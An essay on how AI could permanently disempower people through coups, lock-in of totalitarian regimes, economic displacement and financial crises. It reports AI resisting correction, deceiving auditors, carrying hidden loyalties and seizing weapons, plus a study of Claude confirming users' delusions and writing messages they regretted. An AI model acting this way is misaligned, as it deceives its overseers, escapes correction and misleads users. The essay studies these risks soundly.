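Hidden loyalties would be much harder to find than ordinary bias. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that testers can discover a broad political bias by asking a model many political questions, because the bias shows up every time. A loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances could stay hidden through years of normal use, and testers can't try every situation.

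### Would an AI-enabled coup work?

No army yet has robots that could replace its soldiers, and no government could run a country without its officials. *AI Integrity* accepts that attacks of this kind are unlikely with current AI, but argues that AI could become central to weapons in the near future. Sceptics can accept that AI will keep improving and still point out that armed forces buy equipment slowly and from several suppliers. Armed forces could also refuse to connect weapons to a single model, and require human approval for any use of force inside the country. Removing people from every position where they could refuse would take a series of bad decisions over many years.

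Exclusive access is also hard to keep. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a plotter's opponents would have fairly good AI of their own. But a lead of a few months could be a large advantage if AI had begun to speed up its own development. A company's strongest internal model might then be far ahead of anything the public could use.

Someone plotting a coup with AI would also have to trust the AI. Developers can't yet make models reliably follow anyone's intentions, and a model trained to deceive auditors might deceive the plotter too. This makes a successful coup by a person less likely, but a failed attempt could leave a misaligned system in control of weapons.

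AI could also make coups harder. Soldiers may obey an illegal order out of fear or confusion, but developers could train every military AI system to refuse such orders, and outside experts could test whether it does. In the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter asked why companies train "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual refusals and are the obvious tool for someone plotting a coup. Someone agreed that companies could probably do without them. Another participant objected that AI with strong values of its own might resist legitimate attempts to correct it. If those values turned out to be bad, they would be locked in instead of a dictator's rule.

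Commenters also pointed out that measures against coups can be used to stage one. A government that claimed to be protecting the country could put its allies in charge of supervising AI companies, and leaders who feared that a rival would seize power might try to seize it first. Limiting control to a small, trustworthy group doesn't solve this, and a hacker could still impersonate a member or alter the training code.

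The commenter also argued that working to prevent coups might do little good or even do harm. Suppose that a takeover by a person would destroy 10% of humanity's future potential and a takeover by misaligned AI would destroy all of it. A person's takeover that prevented an AI takeover would then be an improvement if the AI takeover had otherwise been more than 10% likely.

The calculation is right, but its assumptions look wrong. Someone attempting a coup would have to conceal what the AI was doing, weaken its safeguards and act on advice that nobody else had checked, all of which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take control. Audits and strong security reduce the risk of both a coup and an AI takeover. The 10% figure is also invented, and a dictator who could never be removed might harm humanity much more than it implies.

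### How dictatorships usually end

Even if a coup succeeded, the new regime might not last. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed about two thirds of them. About a fifth fell to popular uprisings or gave in to public pressure for democracy, and foreign intervention removed about one in twenty. AI could affect all of these threats to a ruler, though not equally.

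**Revolt** is probably the easiest to suppress. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million people, but they couldn't listen to everyone. AI could listen to nearly everyone. A person speaks very roughly 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At $1 per million tokens, which is more than many small models cost, an AI system could read transcripts of everything a person said for about $8 a year. For a country of 100 million people, that is under $1 billion a year, plus the cost of microphones and transcription. The system could identify people starting to organise before they had met more than a few others.

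Some evidence suggests that a much cruder version works. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. Good weather normally brings out more protesters, but this effect was smaller in places that had bought more of these systems. However, reducing protests is a long way from making a revolution impossible.

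**Defection** matters even more, because a revolt usually succeeds when the security forces won't stop it. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the East German forces didn't shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Police robots with no sympathy for the crowd would end this kind of defection, but the regime would still have human insiders, the group that has most often overthrown dictators. Somebody has to maintain the robots, run the data centres and hold the passwords. An automated regime would have fewer potential traitors, but each could do more damage, and a single engineer might take over the whole system without persuading anyone else. A dictator could hand these jobs to AI as well, but would then depend entirely on its loyalty.

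**Succession** has often changed a regime even when it hasn't ended it. The Soviet Union became less brutal after Stalin died, and China did after Mao. But succession changes regimes less reliably than people tend to assume. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases where a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. The more important effect is the slow drift as each generation of leaders believes a little less in the cause than the one before.

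**Outside pressure** includes invasion, sanctions, foreign broadcasts and support for exiles. The existence of freer and richer countries is also a form of pressure, because it shows people under a dictatorship that they could live differently. AI could help a regime censor information about those countries and cope with sanctions, but it would also give other countries new powers.

### Stable totalitarianism and lock-in

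Totalitarian regimes try to control nearly all of life. In a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan noted that the major ones of the twentieth century did not fall to popular revolt. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed because later leaders lost faith in the system. Caplan concluded that a totalitarian regime could last indefinitely if it solved the problem of succession and had no outside world to compete with. He thought technology could help it last, for example by improving surveillance, extending leaders' lives or allowing the genetic selection of obedient citizens.

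Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't decrease, and rose to 25% if that number fell to one. These are personal guesses from before modern AI, but the gap between the last two implies that he thought almost all the danger came from world government.

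People age, forget and change their minds, so no human institution has kept exactly the same aims for a thousand years. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AGI could keep a regime's aims from changing. AI systems are software, which computers can copy perfectly, so a regime could store its aims in an AI system, keep copies in many places and have them check each other for changes. Later AI officials could consult the original to settle any dispute about what the founders wanted, so a founder's death would matter little. The paper concludes that an institution like this could last for millions of years or more if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

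For a regime to be nearly permanent, its chance of falling each year must be close to zero. If that chance is a constant h, the regime's chance of surviving for T years is (1 − h)^T.

| Chance of falling each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | about 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year could do terrible things for decades, but it would almost certainly not be permanent. To have a good chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk at least 20 times lower. Somewhat better surveillance would hardly be enough, because the regime would probably have to deal with insiders, succession and foreign rivals all at once. The yearly risk might fall as the regime became more secure, or rise as it became rigid and badly informed. Citizens who know that a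 machine is listening will hide their opinions, so a dictator may not learn what they think even from a perfect transcript.

Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, reaches a similar conclusion. He rates stable, expansionist totalitarianism as moderate to high in severity but low in plausibility, because totalitarian states are rare and a modest rise in authoritarianism is much more likely. He makes an exception for powerful persuasion tools, whose effects he considers too hard to analyse. He says his ratings rest on intuition, but he seems right that the modest rise is more likely, since AI is already useful to ordinary dictatorships and a permanent one would need AI far beyond what exists.

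### From one country to the whole world

Even a secure dictatorship in one country would leave most of humanity free. Davidson argues that whoever seized power in the leading AI country could then dominate the world, because the country's technological lead would give it economic and military advantages that no other country could match. But other countries would have reasons to resist, and several have nuclear weapons. They would also have time to react unless the leading country pulled ahead very quickly.

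Control could also spread without conquest. In one of Martin's scenarios, AI makes it possible for small groups to build terrible weapons, so surveillance is needed. Governments agree to monitor everyone for a few years, but the monitoring never ends. In one way this is more worrying than a simple power grab, because sensible people would support the first steps. It would then matter a great deal whether the powers expire and who can inspect the monitoring.

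People in other countries could lose their influence even if the leading country didn't become a dictatorship. A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* worried that if one government, even an elected one, controlled AI powerful enough to rule the world, people in all other countries would have no say in how it used that power. Such a world would be at best a borderline case under the definition of permanent disempowerment, because a few hundred million voters would still have real influence while billions of other people had none.

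Any regime that tried to make itself permanent would be most vulnerable early on. Until it had automated its army, its administration and the industries that supply them, it would depend on people who could refuse to help, and those people would know they might not get another chance to refuse.

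## Could automation leave people without economic power?

Even without a coup, people could also lose the power to refuse if companies and governments gradually stopped needing their work. The economy might be rich enough to keep everyone comfortable, but most people would live on payments they had little power to defend. Employment figures show few signs of this so far. There is a convincing argument that people would lose bargaining power, but a weaker one that they could never get it back.

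### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument most fully. In one of its examples, people in rich countries can easily buy a cup of coffee even if the farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who supply it don't care about them. This works because the suppliers want to earn money and the customers have money to spend, mostly from their own jobs.

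The argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's labour and thinking, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence the more important reason, though it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
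3. If AI does the work, both reasons weaken. A strike achieves little when the employer has a substitute, and people without wages have less to spend. Elections can still change who is in office, but officials may rely on AI systems to write the laws, interpret them and carry them out.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive products. AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
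5. The economy, culture and the state influence each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If all three drift away from what people want, people lose the ability to control resources or influence events. In the extreme case, they can't even keep themselves alive.

Competition could bring this about without anyone intending it, as in Critch's production web. Training an accountant takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI system in minutes and pays no payroll tax or minimum wage for the copy. Expectations of automation can also speed it up. If students think AI will soon do most accounting, fewer will study it, and firms that can't find accountants will automate sooner.

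### Why new jobs might not make up for the old ones

Most adults still have jobs after more than two centuries of automation. Looms and calculators each replaced a narrow skill, so people moved on to work the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI, by contrast, may eventually be able to do nearly all cognitive work, including any new work that appears.

Earlier transitions were painful too. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point to Engels' pause, a period from about 1790 to 1830 when output per worker in Britain grew quickly but real wages stagnated. They cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that new technology makes workers richer only if it makes their labour more valuable and they have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Neither condition would hold if AI could do the same job for less.

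Some economists point out that people would always have something to sell, because some tasks would still be left to people even if machines were better at everything. But those tasks might not pay enough to live on. If computers are plentiful and one that costs 50 cents an hour can do a job, few employers will pay a person much more than that to do it.

Wages might also rise before they fall. Kulveit and colleagues give a simple model, based on work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines take over one task after another. Wages grow at first but collapse before machines can do everything. If that is roughly right, a few years of rising wages would be weak evidence that workers will keep doing well.

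### A worked example

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, with 60 going to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of companies, land and machines. AI then triples output to 300, while wages fall to 15, so the owners receive 285. Restoring the workers' old income would take another 45, or about 16% of the owners' new income.

| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
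| Total output | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 15 | 60 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 285 | 240 |
| Workers' share | 60% | 5% | 20% |

The owners could easily afford this. They would still have six times as much as before, and most rich countries already tax company profits at more than 16%. It is harder to say who would have the power to keep the transfer in place.

Before AI, a general strike would have stopped almost everything. Afterwards, it might reduce output by about 5%, if wages are a rough guide to what workers contribute. The government would also depend on workers much less for revenue. If it taxed wages at 30% and owners' income at 20%, the share of its revenue that came from workers would fall from 69% before AI to 7% afterwards. Even a 100% tax on wages could then raise no more than 5% of output. Workers could still vote, but withholding their labor or taxes would put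 much less pressure on a government that ignored them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In **relative disempowerment**, people may be as rich as before, or richer, but have a shrinking share of economic influence. In the last column of the table, for example, workers can buy everything they used to, but the owners decide what happens to 80% of the economy's income. Restoring the workers' old 60% share would take a transfer of 165, or 58% of what the owners receive, which they would resist much harder than a transfer of 16%.

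In **absolute disempowerment**, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Workers who got no transfer would live on a quarter of their old income. This could happen even with the transfer if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy. Suppose workers spend half of their 60 on food, housing and heating, and those prices triple. Their old standard of living would then cost 120, so the transfer would have to rise to 37%. Entertainment and advice might be almost free by then, but they can't replace food, housing or heating.

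Relative disempowerment is the harder of the two to judge. Most people have always had a small share of the world's income, and that isn't a disaster in itself. But Kulveit and colleagues think losing the ability to direct its resources towards what it values would still be an enormous loss for humanity as a whole. This loss would meet the definition of permanent disempowerment only if people also lost their political influence and couldn't recover it.

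### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already live on income that has little to do with their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. Such a government doesn't need to tax its people much, so they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. It can also pay the army and powerful families to stay loyal. Kulveit et al. and Irwin et al. both expect something similar from a government that lives on taxes from AI companies.

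Kuwait shows what a lack of economic power might look like. The government employs most working citizens, provides free health care and charges no income tax. In May 2024 the emir suspended parliament for up to four years. Kuwaitis didn't become poor, so their situation is much closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

The wider evidence on oil is mixed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over more than a century and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil had this effect only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to collect most of the profits. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. That suggests that having strong institutions before the money arrives matters a great deal.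 Many of the countries likely to gain most from AI do have such institutions, though China is an important exception.

But voters can fail to protect a transfer even in a working democracy. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017. Alaskans still receive a dividend, but the legislature now decides its size each year.

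AI could reduce a government's need for people more than oil wealth does. Oil states still need people to run their ministries, police their streets and build their cities, even if many of those people are foreigners. Good enough AI and robots might be able to do that work instead.

### How the economy, culture and the state affect each other

If people lose influence over the economy, they might use the state or their culture to get it back. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will work reliably, because economic power can also be used to shape the state and culture. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to weaken regulation and make smoking look attractive. An AI company could do the same with far larger profits and more effective means of persuasion.

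Solving a problem in one place can also make people more vulnerable in another. In the worked example, the transfer restores workers' income, but workers who used to finance the government now depend on it for three quarters of that income, which gives the government power over them. Similarly, a state that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains more control over what they read. Giving citizens more direct power over the state would guard against that, but it would also give more power to anyone who can manipulate public opinion.

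The argument about culture is the most speculative. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, and one that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on most ideas, that limit may disappear. Kulveit and colleagues offer one small example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody character called Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, later models learned from that writing, and some models from other companies now adopt the role after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, but it shows that a pattern of behaviour can spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

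### Where things stand in late 2026

The American figures don't show mass unemployment. The rate was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 75,321 announced job cuts in November, 71% more than in October and the most for any November since 2022. But cuts in the first eleven months were 41% lower than a year earlier, and hiring plans for the year were up 36%.

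Employers attributed 28% of November's cuts to AI. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same data, gives a total of 142,393 cuts attributed to AI from January to November, which is 160% more than a year earlier and 21% of all announced cuts. This total is still small for a country where employers typically lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people a month. Many of the companies now citing AI are outside the technology industry. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to cut its supply-chain staff by 20–30% by 2030.

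These numbers depend on what employers say, and an employer may prefer blaming AI to admitting that sales are weak. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that the labour data don't support the attributions. The numbers can also miss jobs lost to AI, because a company that stops hiring graduates announces no layoffs. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones.

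Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement of workers" and that AI was creating some new occupations, according to IANS's *US* (2026). He also wanted the country to prepare for serious disruption, because workers would find it hard to adjust if AI spread quickly.

Labour's share of income is probably a better measure for this argument than unemployment, because it shows how much of the economy's income people earn by working. In the United States, the share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It was 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*).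 A separate government measure, which compares pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy, was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which it is below half (Main Street Independent, 2026, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*).

Most of this fall can't be due to modern AI, because the Bureau's figure had already been mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. Economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from weaker bargaining power, older kinds of automation or changes in how businesses record their income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026). Gregory Daco, the chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that even the recent productivity gains predate AI (cited in Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a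 record low*, 2026).

Kulveit and colleagues, using a different data series, described labour's share as stable at around 60% for over a century. The Bureau's figures suggest that it can fall a long way without voters doing much to reverse it, which supports their argument. But labour's share in the US has fallen 11 points since 2000 and Americans can still vote governments out, so a moderate fall doesn't obviously disempower anyone. A fall from 60% to 5% would be very different, and nothing like it has happened.

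### Disempowerment in conversations with AI

Economic statistics can't show whether people are handing over their judgement to AI as well as their work. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for evidence of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

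The researchers considered a conversation disempowering if it led someone to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and over 95% of its ratings in a validation test were within one level of a human's.

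| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that someone had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

In the severe cases, Claude confirmed people's delusions that they were under surveillance, or told them that their partner was abusive and they had to leave. Some people sent messages Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

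The rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. The rates also vary by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

Two other findings are more worrying. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, but much less often than average when there were signs that the users had acted against their own values. A company that trained its models purely on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. This would be a small example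 of the fourth claim, that institutions reward some things that harm people.

The study covers one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't follow anyone over time. It is also only loosely connected to the larger argument, because people can keep their jobs, savings and votes despite taking bad advice from a chatbot, or lose all three despite having excellent judgement. As a possible link, Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflected human values less well, but they don't test this.

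### Could people live on what they own?

People who own shares in AI companies would gain from automation, so they might not need wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership could keep people comfortable, at least for a while. But at present it would protect only a minority. The richest tenth of American households own almost 90% of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1%. Most people in the world own no shares.

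Even large owners can lose economic power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners were very powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs as the rest of the economy outgrew their land. The same could happen faster with AI. If someone's wealth grows by 5% a year while the economy grows by 30%, after ten years their share of the economy is only 12% of what it was. They could avoid this by owning a share of every part of the economy and reinvesting most of the returns, but that is difficult for anyone who also has to live on those returns.

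Ownership also depends on courts and governments to enforce it, and on owners being able to control what they own. Shareholders can vote to replace a manager, but the vote gives them little control if AI systems make decisions too quickly for anyone to check and any replacement would rely on the same systems.

Still, broad share ownership looks like one of the better protections. A government can cut a benefit in a single budget but would find it much harder to take away shares that nearly every voter holds. People would have to receive the shares while their wages still gave them some bargaining power.

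### Would AI advisers help?

Everyone might also have an AI adviser as good as today's best lawyers and financial experts. It could read a 2,000-page bill overnight, explain how the bill would affect the user, and find thousands of others with the same objection. This could make organising much easier. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose something similar, with AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems.

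An adviser can tell people they are losing influence, but it can't by itself give them anything to bargain with. Companies and governments would have advisers too, and probably better ones. The results of *Who's in Charge?* also suggest that people don't always choose the adviser that serves them best, since users liked many of the conversations that could mislead them.

Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that aligning AI systems with their users wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a factory owner asks an aligned system how to raise profits, and it correctly answers that machines are now cheaper than staff. The owner's competitors get the same answer, as does a minister who asks how to cut the cost of running the tax office. Each system does what its user wants, but together they remove institutions' reasons for looking after people. Making each system more obedient wouldn't change this,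 because the problem comes from what users have an incentive to ask for.

Critics can answer, as Paul Christiano did about the production web, that well-aligned advisers would warn people of the danger and help them avoid it. They could, for example, help factory owners negotiate an agreement. This is a reasonable objection, because people often fail to cooperate when it is hard to negotiate and to check that others keep their word, and AI could make both easier. But even with aligned advisers, factory owners might not want to give up much profit to protect other people's bargaining power, and an adviser that pressed them to do so would be serving someone else.

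### Could voters act in time?

Voters in democracies still have all their formal power, and they have begun to use it in response to AI. *Fed's Barr* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a backlash against the rapid AI build-out helped decide the US midterm elections of November 2026. A government could act before wages fall by taxing AI companies, giving every citizen shares or reserving certain decisions for humans.

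Retired people also show that governments sometimes look after people whose work they don't need. Most pensioners can't put pressure on a government by striking, yet rich countries spend more on pensions than on almost anything else, in large part because pensioners vote. This suggests that votes can protect government payments for decades even when the recipients have no economic bargaining power. But pensioners may be a special case. Workers tolerate the cost of pensions because they expect to receive one themselves, and the owners of AI companies would have no such reason to support people without jobs.

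Kulveit and colleagues worry more about competition between countries. If one country restricts AI to keep people involved, others may overtake it, and the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. They therefore expect limits on AI to be mainly stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence altogether. This is a stronger objection to restrictions on AI than to redistribution. A country could automate as fast as its rivals and still transfer 16% of the proceeds, although some companies might move to wherever the rate was lower.

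Voters might also wait too long to act. If wages rise before they collapse, people will see little reason to act while they have the most power to do so. Acting late would be harder but still possible, because people who had lost their jobs would still be most of the electorate, and a government that ignored their votes would face mass protests. Whether their loss of power became permanent would then depend largely on whether that government had also automated its police and army.

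## Could AI cause a financial collapse?

AI could plausibly help cause a severe financial crisis in two ways. Such a crisis can take away jobs and savings within weeks, much faster than automation, which might take away people's wages over decades. Banks and funds are letting AI systems make more of their trading and lending decisions, and those systems might all try to sell or stop lending at the same moment. Technology companies are also borrowing enormous sums to build data centres, and some borrowers may be unable to repay if AI earns less than they expect. Either could be a catastrophe for the economy, but past crises suggest that people would recover.

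### Why similar models might sell together

Markets work partly because people disagree. When one fund wants to sell, another usually thinks the price is attractive and buys. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI could reduce this disagreement. Only a handful of companies can afford to build the strongest models, so most banks and funds will probably use the same few. Banks and funds also already buy data from the same few suppliers. Their systems may then detect the same danger at the same time. If they all sell, nobody is left to buy, and the price falls further than the news justifies.

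In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system for the G20 countries, also listed correlated trading and dependence on a few AI suppliers among the main weaknesses that AI could make worse.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, point out that financial stability depends on firms mostly getting into trouble for different reasons. A standard formula shows why this matters. Suppose each of n firms has losses that vary with standard deviation σ, and the losses of any two firms have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the average loss is then

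σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the losses of 100 firms are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), their average loss varies only a tenth as much as one firm's. If a shared model raises ρ to 0.3, the average varies 55% as much, and adding more firms barely reduces that variation. This limit is a simple version of what Nagaraj and Lee call the systemic floor. In their mathematical models, differences between firms' systems can limit how far a failure spreads, but lowering the floor requires preventing the shared failure or removing the shared exposure.

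Trading programs much simpler than advanced AI have already contributed to heavy losses by selling at the same time. On 19 October 1987, US shares lost more than a fifth of their value, partly because many investors used programs that sold automatically as prices fell. In August 2007, several funds with similar mathematical strategies lost heavily when they all sold at once.

### The flash crash of May 2010

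The best-known automated crash, on 6 May 2010, took about half an hour. According to the official account by two US regulators, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, markets were already volatile when an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion and tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program was designed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

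The program treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But fast-trading firms were buying contracts and quickly reselling them, often to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts, and orders to buy fell to less than 1% of their morning level.

The exchange's computers then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave buyers time to return. Most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m., 36 minutes after the sale began. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made in the meantime at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

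Kirilenko and colleagues found that the middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In an earlier draft, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices swing more. US prosecutors later said that a London trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to manipulating the market.

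No modern AI took part, and the lasting damage was small. Still, the harm was structural, since each program did roughly what its owner wanted. It also developed too quickly for people to understand it as it happened.

### How one sale forces another

Borrowing makes such episodes more dangerous, because a fund in debt may have to sell even if it expects prices to recover. Suppose a fund holds assets of 10 and owes 9, so its own money, or equity, is 1. Its lenders won't let its assets exceed ten times its equity.

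1. Prices fall by 2%. The assets are now worth 9.8, but the fund still owes 9, so its equity is 0.8.
2. Ten times 0.8 is 8, so the fund must sell assets worth 1.8, about 18% of what it holds, and use the money to repay debt.
3. The sale lowers the price again, and the fund has to sell more.

The effect depends heavily on how much the fund has borrowed:

| Assets as a multiple of equity | Equity lost after a 2% price fall | Share of holdings the fund must sell |
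|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 20% | 18% |
| 20 | 40% | 39% |

One small fund's sale would barely move the price. But suppose many such funds own the same assets, and their combined sale of 18% lowers the price by another 1%. That forces a sale about half as large, which lowers the price by a further 0.5%, and so on. The total fall is about 4%, twice the original fall. If the combined sale lowered the price by 2% or more, the falls wouldn't get smaller, and the selling would continue until the funds failed or somebody with spare cash decided the assets were cheap. The calculation is the same as for cascading power failures, with R = 0.5 in the first case and R = 1 or more in the second.

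Something like this happened in Britain in September 2022. Pension funds had borrowed money to buy more government bonds, and when bond prices fell they had to sell, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds. Hedge funds have since made similar bets, worth nearly £100 billion by late 2025, according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*.

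### Crises that last minutes

Banks face a similar choice at the start of any crisis, which *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) analyses using game theory. A bank can stay, meaning it keeps lending and perhaps buys assets that others are selling, or it can run, meaning it sells assets and calls in loans. Running is an expensive mistake if most banks stay, but if most run, the slowest may go bankrupt. Each bank therefore tries to guess what the others will do and do it before them.

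The collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021 showed how much speed can matter. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

AI systems could process the news and act on it much faster than people. They could also coordinate without communicating, because each would treat the others' trades as information. Danielsson and Uthemann think this could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. They also expect AI to make markets calmer on most days, because it is good at absorbing small shocks. This calm could be misleading, because a bank might trust a system that had done well for ten years but had never been through a crisis.

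Bank runs have sped up even without AI. In 2008, customers withdrew $16.7 billion from the American bank Washington Mutual over ten days. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Exchanges can suspend trading in shares, but that doesn't make banks lend to each other or stop customers from moving their money, so a five-second pause wouldn't have helped Silicon Valley Bank. Danielsson (2025) adds in *AI and financial stability* that regulators can't just switch AI systems off if banks need them to function, because doing so might cause more disruption than it prevents.

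### Would AI systems really behave so alike?

There are good reasons to doubt that AI would cause a financial collapse by making investors act alike. A pension fund that invests for 40 years and a trader who sells everything by the end of the day would want different advice from the same model. Traders also make money by noticing when everyone else has gone too far, so if many AI systems made the same trades, someone would have a reason to build one that traded differently. And people panic and copy each other without AI, as they did in 1929 and 2008.

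Some experimental evidence also supports the sceptics. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, who also co-wrote the paper on the systemic floor, had language models play a trading game previously used to study herding among finance professionals. The models herded less often than the professionals and relied more on their own information. However, they could be led to herd when they were told to maximise profit and herding was profitable.

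That exception matters a lot, because running is often the profitable choice in a real crisis. AI may therefore lead to fewer emotional bubbles and panics but do little to prevent runs in which each bank has a sound reason to leave first. Nobody has yet seen how banks' AI systems behave in a major crisis, so the claim that AI will make crises worse rests mainly on theory.

### The borrowing that pays for AI

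The evidence about debt is much firmer, because the companies have already borrowed the money. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, the financing of AI has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one part of the financial system is more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the main figures:

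- Hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. This is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.
- Chipmakers and data-centre operators are borrowing too. Together with the hyperscalers, they are borrowing more than the UK government.
- The hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

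The $4 trillion includes leases, guarantees and purchase commitments as well as ordinary debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). It is not a forecast of losses, and most of it will cause no trouble if the companies remain as profitable as they are now.

"Circular" financing is harder to judge. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. A bank may then lend it more because its sales look strong. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a customer.

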